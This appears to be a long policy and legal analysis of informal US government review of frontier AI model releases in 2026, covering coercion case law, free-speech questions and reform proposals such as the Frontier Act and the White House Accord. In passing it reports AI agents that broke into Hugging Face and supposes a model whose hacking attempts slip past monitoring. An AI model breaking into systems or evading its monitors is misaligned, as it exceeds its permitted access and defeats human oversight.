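Publishing test reports also exposes weak methods. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation and was about to join the University of California, Berkeley, gave the AP the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct can miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it. Other researchers can notice this flaw in the test only if they know how the test worked.

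The AP compares this with car safety, where the government crashes vehicles, analyses the data and publishes it. Few drivers would put much trust in a crash rating if the carmaker could edit it, or if it came from an official who had already promised the carmaker a launch date. Private evaluators can't fully replace government testers because, as the AP notes, the large developers can limit their access or drop them. So government testers need some independence from the companies and the officials negotiating with them.

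The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. ONCD later declined to produce key documents on the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What officials could publish safely

The case for secrecy is strongest for cyber findings. R&D World reports that Mythos and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws unknown to the software makers. Publishing details of such a flaw before a patch is ready, or the text of a working jailbreak, would help attackers.

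Much of what outsiders need is less sensitive:

| Part of a report | What outsiders would learn | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of testing and the version tested | Whether officials finished before the launch | Low once the model is out |
| Areas tested, and whether safeguards were on | What a reassuring result does and does not cover | Low |
| Overall results beside those of older models | Whether the danger has grown | Moderate, since it shows attackers which models are most useful |
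| Test tasks | Whether the test was sound | High while testers still use them |
| Jailbreaks and unpatched flaws | How an attack works | High until someone fixes them |

CAISI's own reports show that this division can work. In its summary for GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote that the model's safeguards allow help with developing cyber attacks and block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. CAISI also warned that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards. A business or a legislator can learn a good deal from these findings, which don't explain how to carry out an attack.

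If a summary of GLM-5.2's weaknesses was safe to publish in July, a similar one for GPT-5.6 probably was too, at least once OpenAI had fixed what the testers found. Officials could object that even a general warning invites attackers to look for the weakness, but that objection applies more strongly to GLM-5.2. It is an open-weight model, so nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI hosts GPT-5.6 and can change its safeguards.

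## When a government request becomes coercion: the law

A developer can legally ignore a government request to hold back a model. But the Supreme Court has treated some government requests as coercion because the official's power and manner left the recipient little choice. Whether the June request to OpenAI was coercive depends largely on what officials told the company, which neither side has published. A developer would struggle to win in court even if it had been coerced.

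### Licences, orders and requests

A licence requirement makes an activity, such as selling a new medicine, unlawful until the government consents. An order requires a particular company to do something or to stop, with penalties if it disobeys. A request carries no penalty. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick combined the first two in June, when he ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence for two models, whereas the White House offices that approached OpenAI made a request.

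An executive order alone cannot create a licensing power. It directs executive branch officials, who can use only the powers that the Constitution or Congress has given them. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because neither the Constitution nor Congress had authorized it. President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, but Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, cites no specific statute as its authority.

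Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) concludes that the administration would have needed a statute, existing or new, to impose a mandatory licence, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt without one. If so, the president gave up very little when he disclaimed licensing in section 3(c). In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also think Congress would have to act. They cite the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance, but allow that emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency.

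Officials don't need a statute to ask a company for something, so a request is the obvious tool for an office without regulatory powers.

### Bantam Books: notices to a bookseller

The leading case on informal pressure is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from obscene publications. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors notices on official stationery listing books and magazines it considered "objectionable" for readers under 18. The titles included the novel *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*.

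The commission sent at least 35 notices to one wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, asking for its cooperation and telling it that the police had the lists. The commission usually added that it had a duty to recommend prosecuting people who sold obscene material. A police officer generally visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein stopped taking orders for the listed titles and returned unsold copies to the publishers.

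Four publishers sued. The state replied that the commission was only advising booksellers of their legal rights. The Court ruled for the publishers, eight to one according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bantam Books Inc. v. Sullivan*. It agreed that Silverstein was "free" to ignore the notices, since refusing would have broken no law, but held that the firm had not complied voluntarily. The Court wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". Rhode Island had in effect created a system of censorship without notice, a hearing or review by a judge.

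The White House said of GPT-5.6 that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Under *Bantam Books*, that is not enough by itself to defeat a claim of coercion, because Silverstein was also formally free to decide.

### NRA v. Vullo: an offer to an insurer

The current test for coercion comes from *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in May 2024. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which can investigate and penalise insurers. Shortly after the Parkland school shooting of February 2018, she met executives of Lloyd's of London, which underwrote insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members.

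According to the NRA, Vullo raised breaches of insurance law that had nothing to do with the NRA, and said she would be "less interested" in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. In April, she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their relationships with the NRA.

An appeals court threw out the NRA's claim. It found the letters even-handed in tone and the Lloyd's meeting a legitimate part of enforcing the law. The Supreme Court disagreed, unanimously according to Justia's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). It held that a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. The justices endorsed four factors that lower courts had been using as a guide:

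- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority;
- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

No single factor decides whether a request is coercive. A threat can be implied, and an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat of punishment. Some of the NRA's insurance broke New York law, and Vullo could pursue those breaches, but not as a way of suppressing the group's advocacy.

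Two parts of the case limit its value to later plaintiffs. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in a separate opinion that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since enforcing any law involves coercion, and that a plaintiff must also show how the coercion restricted speech. The Court also ruled only on the NRA's allegations, which it had to assume were true. It left the appeals court free to consider whether Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. That court dismissed the suit in 2025, according to Wikipedia's article on the case, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

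### Murthy v. Missouri: who can sue

A month after *Vullo*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a larger dispute over informal pressure, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), without ruling on whether anyone had been coerced. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Some messages were blunt, including one in which a White House official, unhappy with Facebook's answers about vaccine misinformation, wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it."

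A lower court had barred officials from coercing or "significantly encouraging" platforms to suppress protected speech. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and had begun doing so before most of the officials' messages arrived. The plaintiffs also wanted protection from future pressure, so they had to show a substantial risk that officials would soon cause a platform to restrict one of them. By 2022, when they sued, the exchanges between officials and platforms had largely died down.

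Sperry (2024) wrote in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* that challenging "backdoor censorship" had become much harder. A developer would start in a better position than the social media users in that case did, because it would be challenging pressure on itself and would know what officials had said to it.

### A request to postpone a model

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on Thursday, and on Monday a senior official calls to ask for a two-week delay. The table shows how the *Vullo* factors apply to that call and what is publicly known about GPT-5.6.

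| Factor | Suggests persuasion | Suggests coercion | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The caller advises the president and cannot restrict the model | The caller can impose export controls by letter | Two White House offices without that power made the request; Lutnick, who has it, reportedly called |
| Wording | "We'd like you to wait while banks repair these flaws" | "Don't launch until we have signed off" | No text is public; Lutnick reportedly warned against going ahead without sign-off |
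| Consequences | The caller promises that nothing will follow if the company launches | The caller mentions what happened to Claude Fable 5, or offers to drop an unrelated inquiry | No reported threat or offer |
| The company's understanding | Staff discuss the reasons and feel able to refuse | Directors record that they are waiting to avoid an order | OpenAI called the preview the best path to a wide release and has not said it felt threatened |

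The strongest sign of coercion is that an official has power over the company and suggests they will use it. A regulator can make a polite request without coercing anyone, and a rude adviser may have nothing to threaten the company with. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that courts have acknowledged that the line between a request and coercion isn't always clear, and judges often look at all the circumstances together.

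The reported call from Lutnick comes closest to evidence of coercion. Because the directive to Anthropic was so recent, a chief executive could reasonably have taken a warning from Lutnick as a threat, even if Lutnick never mentioned export controls. But the account of the call comes from unnamed sources, and Altman publicly criticised the arrangement, which an intimidated company might have avoided doing. The evidence leaves coercion possible but far from proven.

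Private records could change that. In the NRA's case, minutes of a Lloyd's board meeting showed that the company thought the state's investigation had turned guns into a "regulatory" and "legal" matter. Similar minutes from OpenAI would be much better evidence than its launch post, which it wrote for customers and officials.

A developer that now receives a request has more evidence of coercion than OpenAI had in June, because Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, referred publicly to consequences in testimony to Congress in July.

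### Why a developer would struggle to win

The government would first argue that OpenAI had consented. Under *Murthy*, a court would ask whether the company had acted on its own judgement, and OpenAI published its own safety reasons for a phased release. OpenAI could cite Altman's statement that it had planned an open launch, but the government could then use the company's launch post as evidence against it.

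OpenAI would also struggle to get a useful remedy. The NRA could seek damages because a federal civil rights statute allows such suits against state officials. No equivalent statute covers federal officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow damages against a federal agent accused of retaliating for protected speech. OpenAI would therefore need an injunction against future pressure. Because the preview was over by 9 July, OpenAI would have to show that officials were likely to apply such pressure again. The government's framework for repeated reviews would help show this, though OpenAI would weaken its claim by taking part willingly.

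Developers also have commercial reasons not to sue officials whose goodwill they need for the next launch. The Court faced a similar problem in *Bantam Books*, where a distributor stood to lose too little from a few missing titles to justify a lawsuit, so it let the publishers sue. Customers shut out of a model have a weaker claim than those publishers, because in *Murthy* the Court rejected a general right to sue over someone else's censorship and required a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". A bank with a signed contract for GPT-5.6 might meet that standard, but a member of the public who only wanted to try the model probably would not.

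Companies normally challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside final agency action that is unlawful or arbitrary. A telephone request is unlikely to count as final action because it does not change anyone's legal rights. A judge may also have no written decision to examine for reasons. An unwritten request is therefore harder to challenge, whether or not the official intended that.

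Anthropic received a written directive in June, but export law creates a different obstacle to challenging it in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public comment and judicial review. Civil penalties are an exception and require notice and a hearing. A company that has only been told to obtain a licence can't use the Administrative Procedure Act to argue that the decision was arbitrary or badly explained.

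A company can still argue in court that an export decision violates the Constitution or goes beyond what Congress authorised. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recognised both kinds of claim under an earlier export statute in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992). It is doubtful whether remote use of a model is an export, and a challenge on that ground is of the second kind, so the exemption would not have barred Anthropic's best argument. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, but this helps the government less when the dispute is over what a statute means.

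The government can also withdraw a measure before a court rules on it. Courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to annul, unless the government seems likely to repeat what it did. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer, sued over the directive. Anthropic had more success against the Pentagon, when a federal judge found the Pentagon's supply chain designation unconstitutional, but that was a formal designation that the government had not withdrawn.

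### Whether releasing a model is speech

*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, so a developer relying on them must show that releasing a model is speech. Mark and Scher treat this as an open question. The closest precedents concern computer code, and two of them arose from export rules.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement that he get an arms-export licence before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court ruled that the program was protected speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which programmers read and discuss, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not bind later courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected, but that judges should consider what it can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it.

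Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms used to train and run a model, because people write them, read them and teach them to one another. They think it probably does not cover the weights, which are numbers that instruct a machine and that people don't discuss individually. Critics of regulation reply that this distinction fails for language models because their function is to produce language. Mark and Scher take the objection seriously but reject it. They also favour restricting dangerous models, so a developer's lawyers would no doubt read the same cases differently.

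OpenAI was selling access to GPT-5.6 and did not plan to publish its weights or training code, so its best argument would rest on the text the model produces. Mark and Scher think the text a person produces with a model is probably protected as that person's speech. The Supreme Court has also protected the right to receive information, even foreign propaganda. On this view, delaying a model is rather like delaying a new printing press. The government could answer that it was concerned about a tool for breaking into computers, and that customers could still write whatever they liked with GPT-5.5.

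The official's reason for asking would matter a great deal. If an official asked for a two-week delay because the model's answers criticised the president, the request would target a viewpoint, and the developer would have a strong claim if there was also a threat. If the official wanted to give banks time to repair software, the request would be about what the model can do, and *Junger* suggests that a court would give that reason considerable weight. The known reasons for the GPT-5.6 request are of the second kind, which is easier to defend.

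Even if a release is speech, Congress could probably require approval for it. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing scheme with adequate procedural safeguards. Informal review has fewer safeguards than such a scheme would need. If a court found that officials had coerced a developer into delaying protected speech, the absence of a deadline, a written decision and an appeal would count against the government, much as the lack of a hearing or judicial review counted against Rhode Island.

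### The government's reply

The government would say that officials are allowed to ask for cooperation on security and that companies are allowed to refuse. The U.S. Supreme Court supported the first claim in *Vullo*, writing that an official can share her views freely and try, even forcefully, to persuade others to follow her lead. If every request for a delay counted as coercion, officials could warn a company about a planned attack but could not safely suggest a response.

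An official can also mention a legal power without acting improperly. If Commerce honestly believes that export law covers a model, the developer may prefer a phone call to an unexpected directive. The call becomes a problem under *Vullo* when the official uses the power as leverage to suppress speech.

The second half of the reply is harder to defend, because a company must be able to refuse without being punished. Officials can make that clear, as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did in *Murthy*, where it typically told platforms that it would take no action, "favorable or unfavorable", whatever they did with the reports it forwarded. Section 3(c) of the executive order contains no such promise. The Brennan Center wrote in June that developers were well aware they could face "legal and financial backlash" if they released a model without the government's approval.

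When Anthropic did not take Fable 5 offline that month, the government issued an export directive within hours. The government can say that it used a legal power only after persuasion had failed. But the next developer to receive a request will know that a directive followed Anthropic's refusal, even if the official who calls never mentions it.

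## Why inconsistent review worries developers, officials and critics, and what they propose

Courts can do little about a request that officials make by telephone, so most people who object to informal review want a better procedure or a new law. Some would let officials block a dangerous model, while others would let them only test it. Defenders of the current arrangement have one good reply to nearly all of these critics: a flexible process can deal with a new danger long before Congress does.

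### Launch dates that nobody can predict

On 26 June, the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on its website. The post called the president's executive order an involuntary licensing system in practice. The author's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence.

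OpenAI had a narrower complaint. It accepted testing but asked for a repeatable process, which Altman later said should be "understandable, fair, quick". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out in the spring that many frontier models come out within a few months, so a company may face the same uncertainty several times a year. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the result as a "shadow AI policy", in which companies have to deal with personalities and politics as much as rules.

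A short delay with no known end date can harm businesses more than a long delay with one. Suppose a start-up wants to build a product on a new model. If the model's developer knows that a review takes 30 days, it can promise the model for 1 August, and the start-up can sign contracts for that date. If officials ask the developer to wait without giving a date, the start-up may build on a competitor's model instead, even if the wait turns out to last only two weeks.

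The objection that legislation moves too slowly is strong here. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the meeting of AI and politics to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to hurry Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a full day to say hello. In June, Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 reached the White House on a Thursday, and the Commerce Department acted the next day. On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) still described federal legislation as largely stalled.

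But the need for speed justifies only the first call. Once officials have put a model on hold, they have time to tell the developer what worries them and when to expect an answer.

### Different treatment for different companies

The White House made the request to OpenAI, while Commerce issued the order to Anthropic, and Gold found AI companies confused about who was in charge. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Bessent thought National Cyber Director Cairncross was too slow, while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved.

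Brad Carson heads Public First, a bipartisan super PAC (a group that can raise unlimited money for elections) that supports AI safety. He told CNN that the Fable 5 episode showed an "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless approach". But he called it "certainly appropriate" for the government to recall a dangerous model if officials acted openly and fairly.

Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, which explains why one company received an order and the other a request. It does not explain why jailbreaks counted for more against Fable 5 than against GPT-5.6. Officials may have had a good reason, such as a difference in the underlying models' capabilities, but they published no decision that outsiders could check.

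Unequal treatment is easier to defend when a law sets it out in advance, because a small company can then work out its duties without contacts in Washington. The Frontier Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July, would put heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, said "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

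### Room for favour and retaliation

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries that officials could secretly demand control over a model's output as a condition of release. It cites the administration's order against "woke AI" and attempts to punish critics.

A month before the Fable 5 shutdown, the free-market James Madison Institute published much the same warning. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) argued that officials who can keep a developer from earning revenue on a finished model can extract concessions. They might first ask for proof that the model won't help build a cyberweapon, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

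Loesel's example was China, which in 2022 began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it added security assessments for public generative AI services. Regulators then began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety.

Neither author shows that American officials have made such a demand. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its argument is about what a secret power would allow, and secrecy would also make abuse hard to detect.

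The best objection to putting review into law is that officials can abuse formal powers too. China's registration system is formal, so a law would not be enough without courts able to overrule the reviewers. Loesel wanted no new power and proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI their most novel models a few weeks before release. Anthropic did something close to this with Fable 5, and still had to withdraw the model three days after launch. Voluntary testing does not limit the export powers officials already have.

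### Lost ground to China, and what review has cost

David Sacks made the best-known version of the China argument in July, when he wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race". The intelligence firm Stratfor had made a similar prediction on 30 June, writing in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the limits threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. Later that day, Commerce lifted the licence requirement on Anthropic's models.

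The measured effects are much smaller than the predicted ones. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached general release 13 days after its preview. These figures measure only access to the models, and there is no public count of customers who left either company or switched to a Chinese model because of the restrictions. At least one business, Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, objected strongly enough to sue.

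Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. If the lead is six months, 13 days is about 7 percent of it and 19 days is about 10 percent.

If a fixed review delayed every American model by 30 days, the lead that customers see would shrink by a month and then stay there, provided that developers kept working on the next model during the review. The China argument is therefore fairly weak against a short review with a deadline, stronger against an open-ended hold, and strongest against an order like the one in June, which barred foreign customers altogether.

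Foreign distrust of American AI could outlast the restrictions. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told Axios that the government had undermined its own programme for exporting American AI by being willing to cut off all foreign use of the best American models. At that week's G7 summit, there was much talk of "tech sovereignty", the idea that countries should not rely on American companies. This is evidence that possible customers are worried, but it does not yet show that American companies have lost sales.

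Anthropic's stock market listing gives a little more evidence. Before it listed, the company repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Anthropic* (2026) in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. As reported, that warning concerned the company's own choices, not losses from government review. Investors still bought $81 billion of shares on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record, so the June shutdown did not deter them, though outsiders can't tell whether it lowered the price they paid.

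On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares closed 15.9 percent higher. The rise can't be credited to the delay, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and Amodei's essay that day contained other news. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that investors noticed a passage on how Claude had sped up in-house software development, and that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Still, investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster.

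### Tests without a pass mark

The safety complaint is that a review can delay a model without making it safer. The Foundation for American Innovation post argued that officials did not seem to know which safeguards would make them comfortable with the wide release of a model as capable as Mythos. If so, a developer could get through a review just by waiting until officials stopped asking questions.

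Testing can still be useful without a pass mark. CAISI's staff found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within a day, and Altman credited the July talks with "many changes" to GPT-5.6. Detailed standards also go out of date. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent AI testing. In a statement from Fathom (2026), he said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

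Fathom supports the Frontier Act because it would fix the goal and let the tests change. Developers would have to show "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Competing private organisations, licensed by the government, would verify this and could improve their methods as models changed. An organisation whose checks proved unreliable could lose its licence. People could still disagree about what counts as "adequate", but developers would know which standard was in dispute.

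A test just before release can also come too late, because developers use new models internally first, and a model could cause harm while its developer is still using it for research. WPXI reports that METR, one of the private organisations that evaluated GPT-5.6, examined this internal use at Anthropic in the autumn. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to help from AI.

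### Where left and right agree

Critics from both sides agree most about procedure. Carson, Loesel and the two think tanks all object to unwritten conditions, as did the coalition that asked the White House to publish its framework. Several bills also have sponsors from both parties. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan lead the Frontier Act, and Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill in September.

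They disagree about whether anyone should be able to block a model. Loesel wants officials to have no power to do so, while Carson and the Center for American Progress accept such a power with safeguards. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to ban "superintelligence" permanently. They define it as systems that match or exceed human abilities, or could overpower humans, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

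Senior Republicans have been less enthusiastic about new laws. Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress shouldn't rush. Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

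Bessent suggested a different remedy, telling a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" is to hold developers liable for what they build, according to Bracken (2026), in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even if no one reviews its launches. But lawsuits come after the harm, and liability is less useful against a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

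Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a bill passing, though the White House may oppose it. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

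### What Amodei asked for on 30 November

Anthropic suffered the harshest government intervention of the year, yet its chief executive wants officials to have more power to block models, not less. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. Mynavi News describes them as follows, for companies at or near the frontier:

- **risk assessments** when a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when it releases one, and public reports of serious incidents;
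- **mandatory testing and audits** by the government or by outsiders it approves, with a power to block release, training or internal use if a model poses an unacceptable risk;
- **embedded evaluators**, independent experts who have nearly the same access as employees;
- **a waiting period** of about 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve its successor, which regulators could extend;
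- **safety standards that rise with capability**, with a power to block training or deployment if a model's safeguards fall short.

The power to block would be broader than anything officials used in June, because it would cover training and internal use. For Amodei, the important difference is that officials would have to follow a clear procedure, which Anthropic did not get then.

The China objection matters most for the waiting period, because waits can add up over generations of models. If a 60-day wait delayed each of four successive models by the full 60 days, the fourth would be 240 days late, longer than a six-month lead. The real delay would be smaller, since staff could keep working with older models. Amodei's answer is to slow China down too. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants to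 stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. His plan therefore depends a good deal on those controls working.

Anthropic planned to try its own, shorter waiting period of 14 days. Understandably, a company would not accept the full wait while its competitors accept none, and this is also Amodei's argument for a law.

Critics attacked the proposal from opposite directions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) judged it more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI, but reported that safety experts thought it would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Sacks had long accused Anthropic of promoting fear to get regulation that suited it. Anthropic could easily afford the testing, while smaller developers near the frontier might struggle to. But the rules would also bind Anthropic at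 the stages where it gains most from moving quickly, which makes it less likely that Anthropic proposed them to gain an advantage.

### The remedies compared

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose each restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. The table lists this plan and the others alongside the executive order they would add to or replace.

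| Proposal | Who decides | Standard | Time limit | Power to block | Appeal or outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA sets the threshold; the order names nobody to rule on a release | Secret | Up to 30 days of early access | None | None |
| Amodei's principles | A government authority, using its own or approved outside tests | Unacceptable risk, and safeguards that match capability | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build its successor | Release, training and internal use | A clear procedure |
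| Center for American Progress | The president, under a new law | Left to Congress | Temporary, with no length given | Yes | Disclosure, courts and perhaps Congress |
| Frontier Act | The commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | None in WLRN's summary | Can suspend or restrict development | Licensed private organisations assess developers; no appeal in WLRN's summary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No official named in WLRN's summary | None in WLRN's summary | None in WLRN's summary | Developers must be able to shut systems down | None in WLRN's summary |
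| White House Accord | The company | Set by the company, with shared best practices | None for a launch | None for officials | An outside auditor and a board committee |

If the Frontier Act had been in force when officials approached OpenAI in June, the commerce secretary would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have been hard to show for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed below its own critical threshold, so he probably could not have ordered a limited preview. An official could still have phoned OpenAI to ask for one.

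Fathom noticed a version of this gap and wants the government to have more ways of making companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Its concern is safety, but the gap would also encourage informal review to continue, because officials worried about a moderate risk would have no formal power and good reason to call the company instead.

The Center for American Progress would apply its safeguards to any restriction "regardless of the authority used". They would cover the export order against Anthropic, which current law mostly shields from court review, but they might not cover a request that a company accepts. To cover the GPT-5.6 case, Congress would also have to regulate requests, perhaps by making officials publish, within a set number of days, any request to delay or narrow a launch.

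The Kill Switch Act would have made little difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic could already cut off their customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The bill is more relevant to AI agents that get out of control, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

Amodei and the Frontier Act's sponsors also disagree about state regulation. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. The sponsors want uniform national standards, to avoid rules that vary by state. Under Amodei's plan, a developer could still face a second review in California after a federal one. That would be stricter but would make launch dates harder to predict.

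### What the White House Accord requires

The administration chose a voluntary arrangement instead. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of checks. Each company agreed to:

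- monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive their reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The White House appears to have changed direction, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In June the White House ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of models before release, and in September it endorsed what Trump called "self-policing". The accord's signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to turn its steps into law.

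On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day, a weaker commitment than the others.

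One advantage of these checks over a review before release is that they cover training and continue after launch. But their value depends on the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could hire different auditors who run different tests, and the results would not show which company was safer.

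The Accord also leaves open who can hold back a release. Suppose an auditor reports, two weeks before a model's launch, that the company's monitoring misses some of the model's attempts to break into other systems. The board committee has to see that the company fixes the problem, but the Accord does not require the launch to wait. The company could release the model and improve the monitoring later, and officials would have no more power to stop the release than they had before the Accord.

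A favourable audit would not stop officials from intervening either. The auditor judges whether the controls work as intended, not whether criminals could misuse the model or whether banks need time to repair their software before the release. Officials worried about those risks could still ask for a limited preview, and Commerce could still send an export letter.

Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom. Officials could respond only with the informal pressure and export powers they had used in June.
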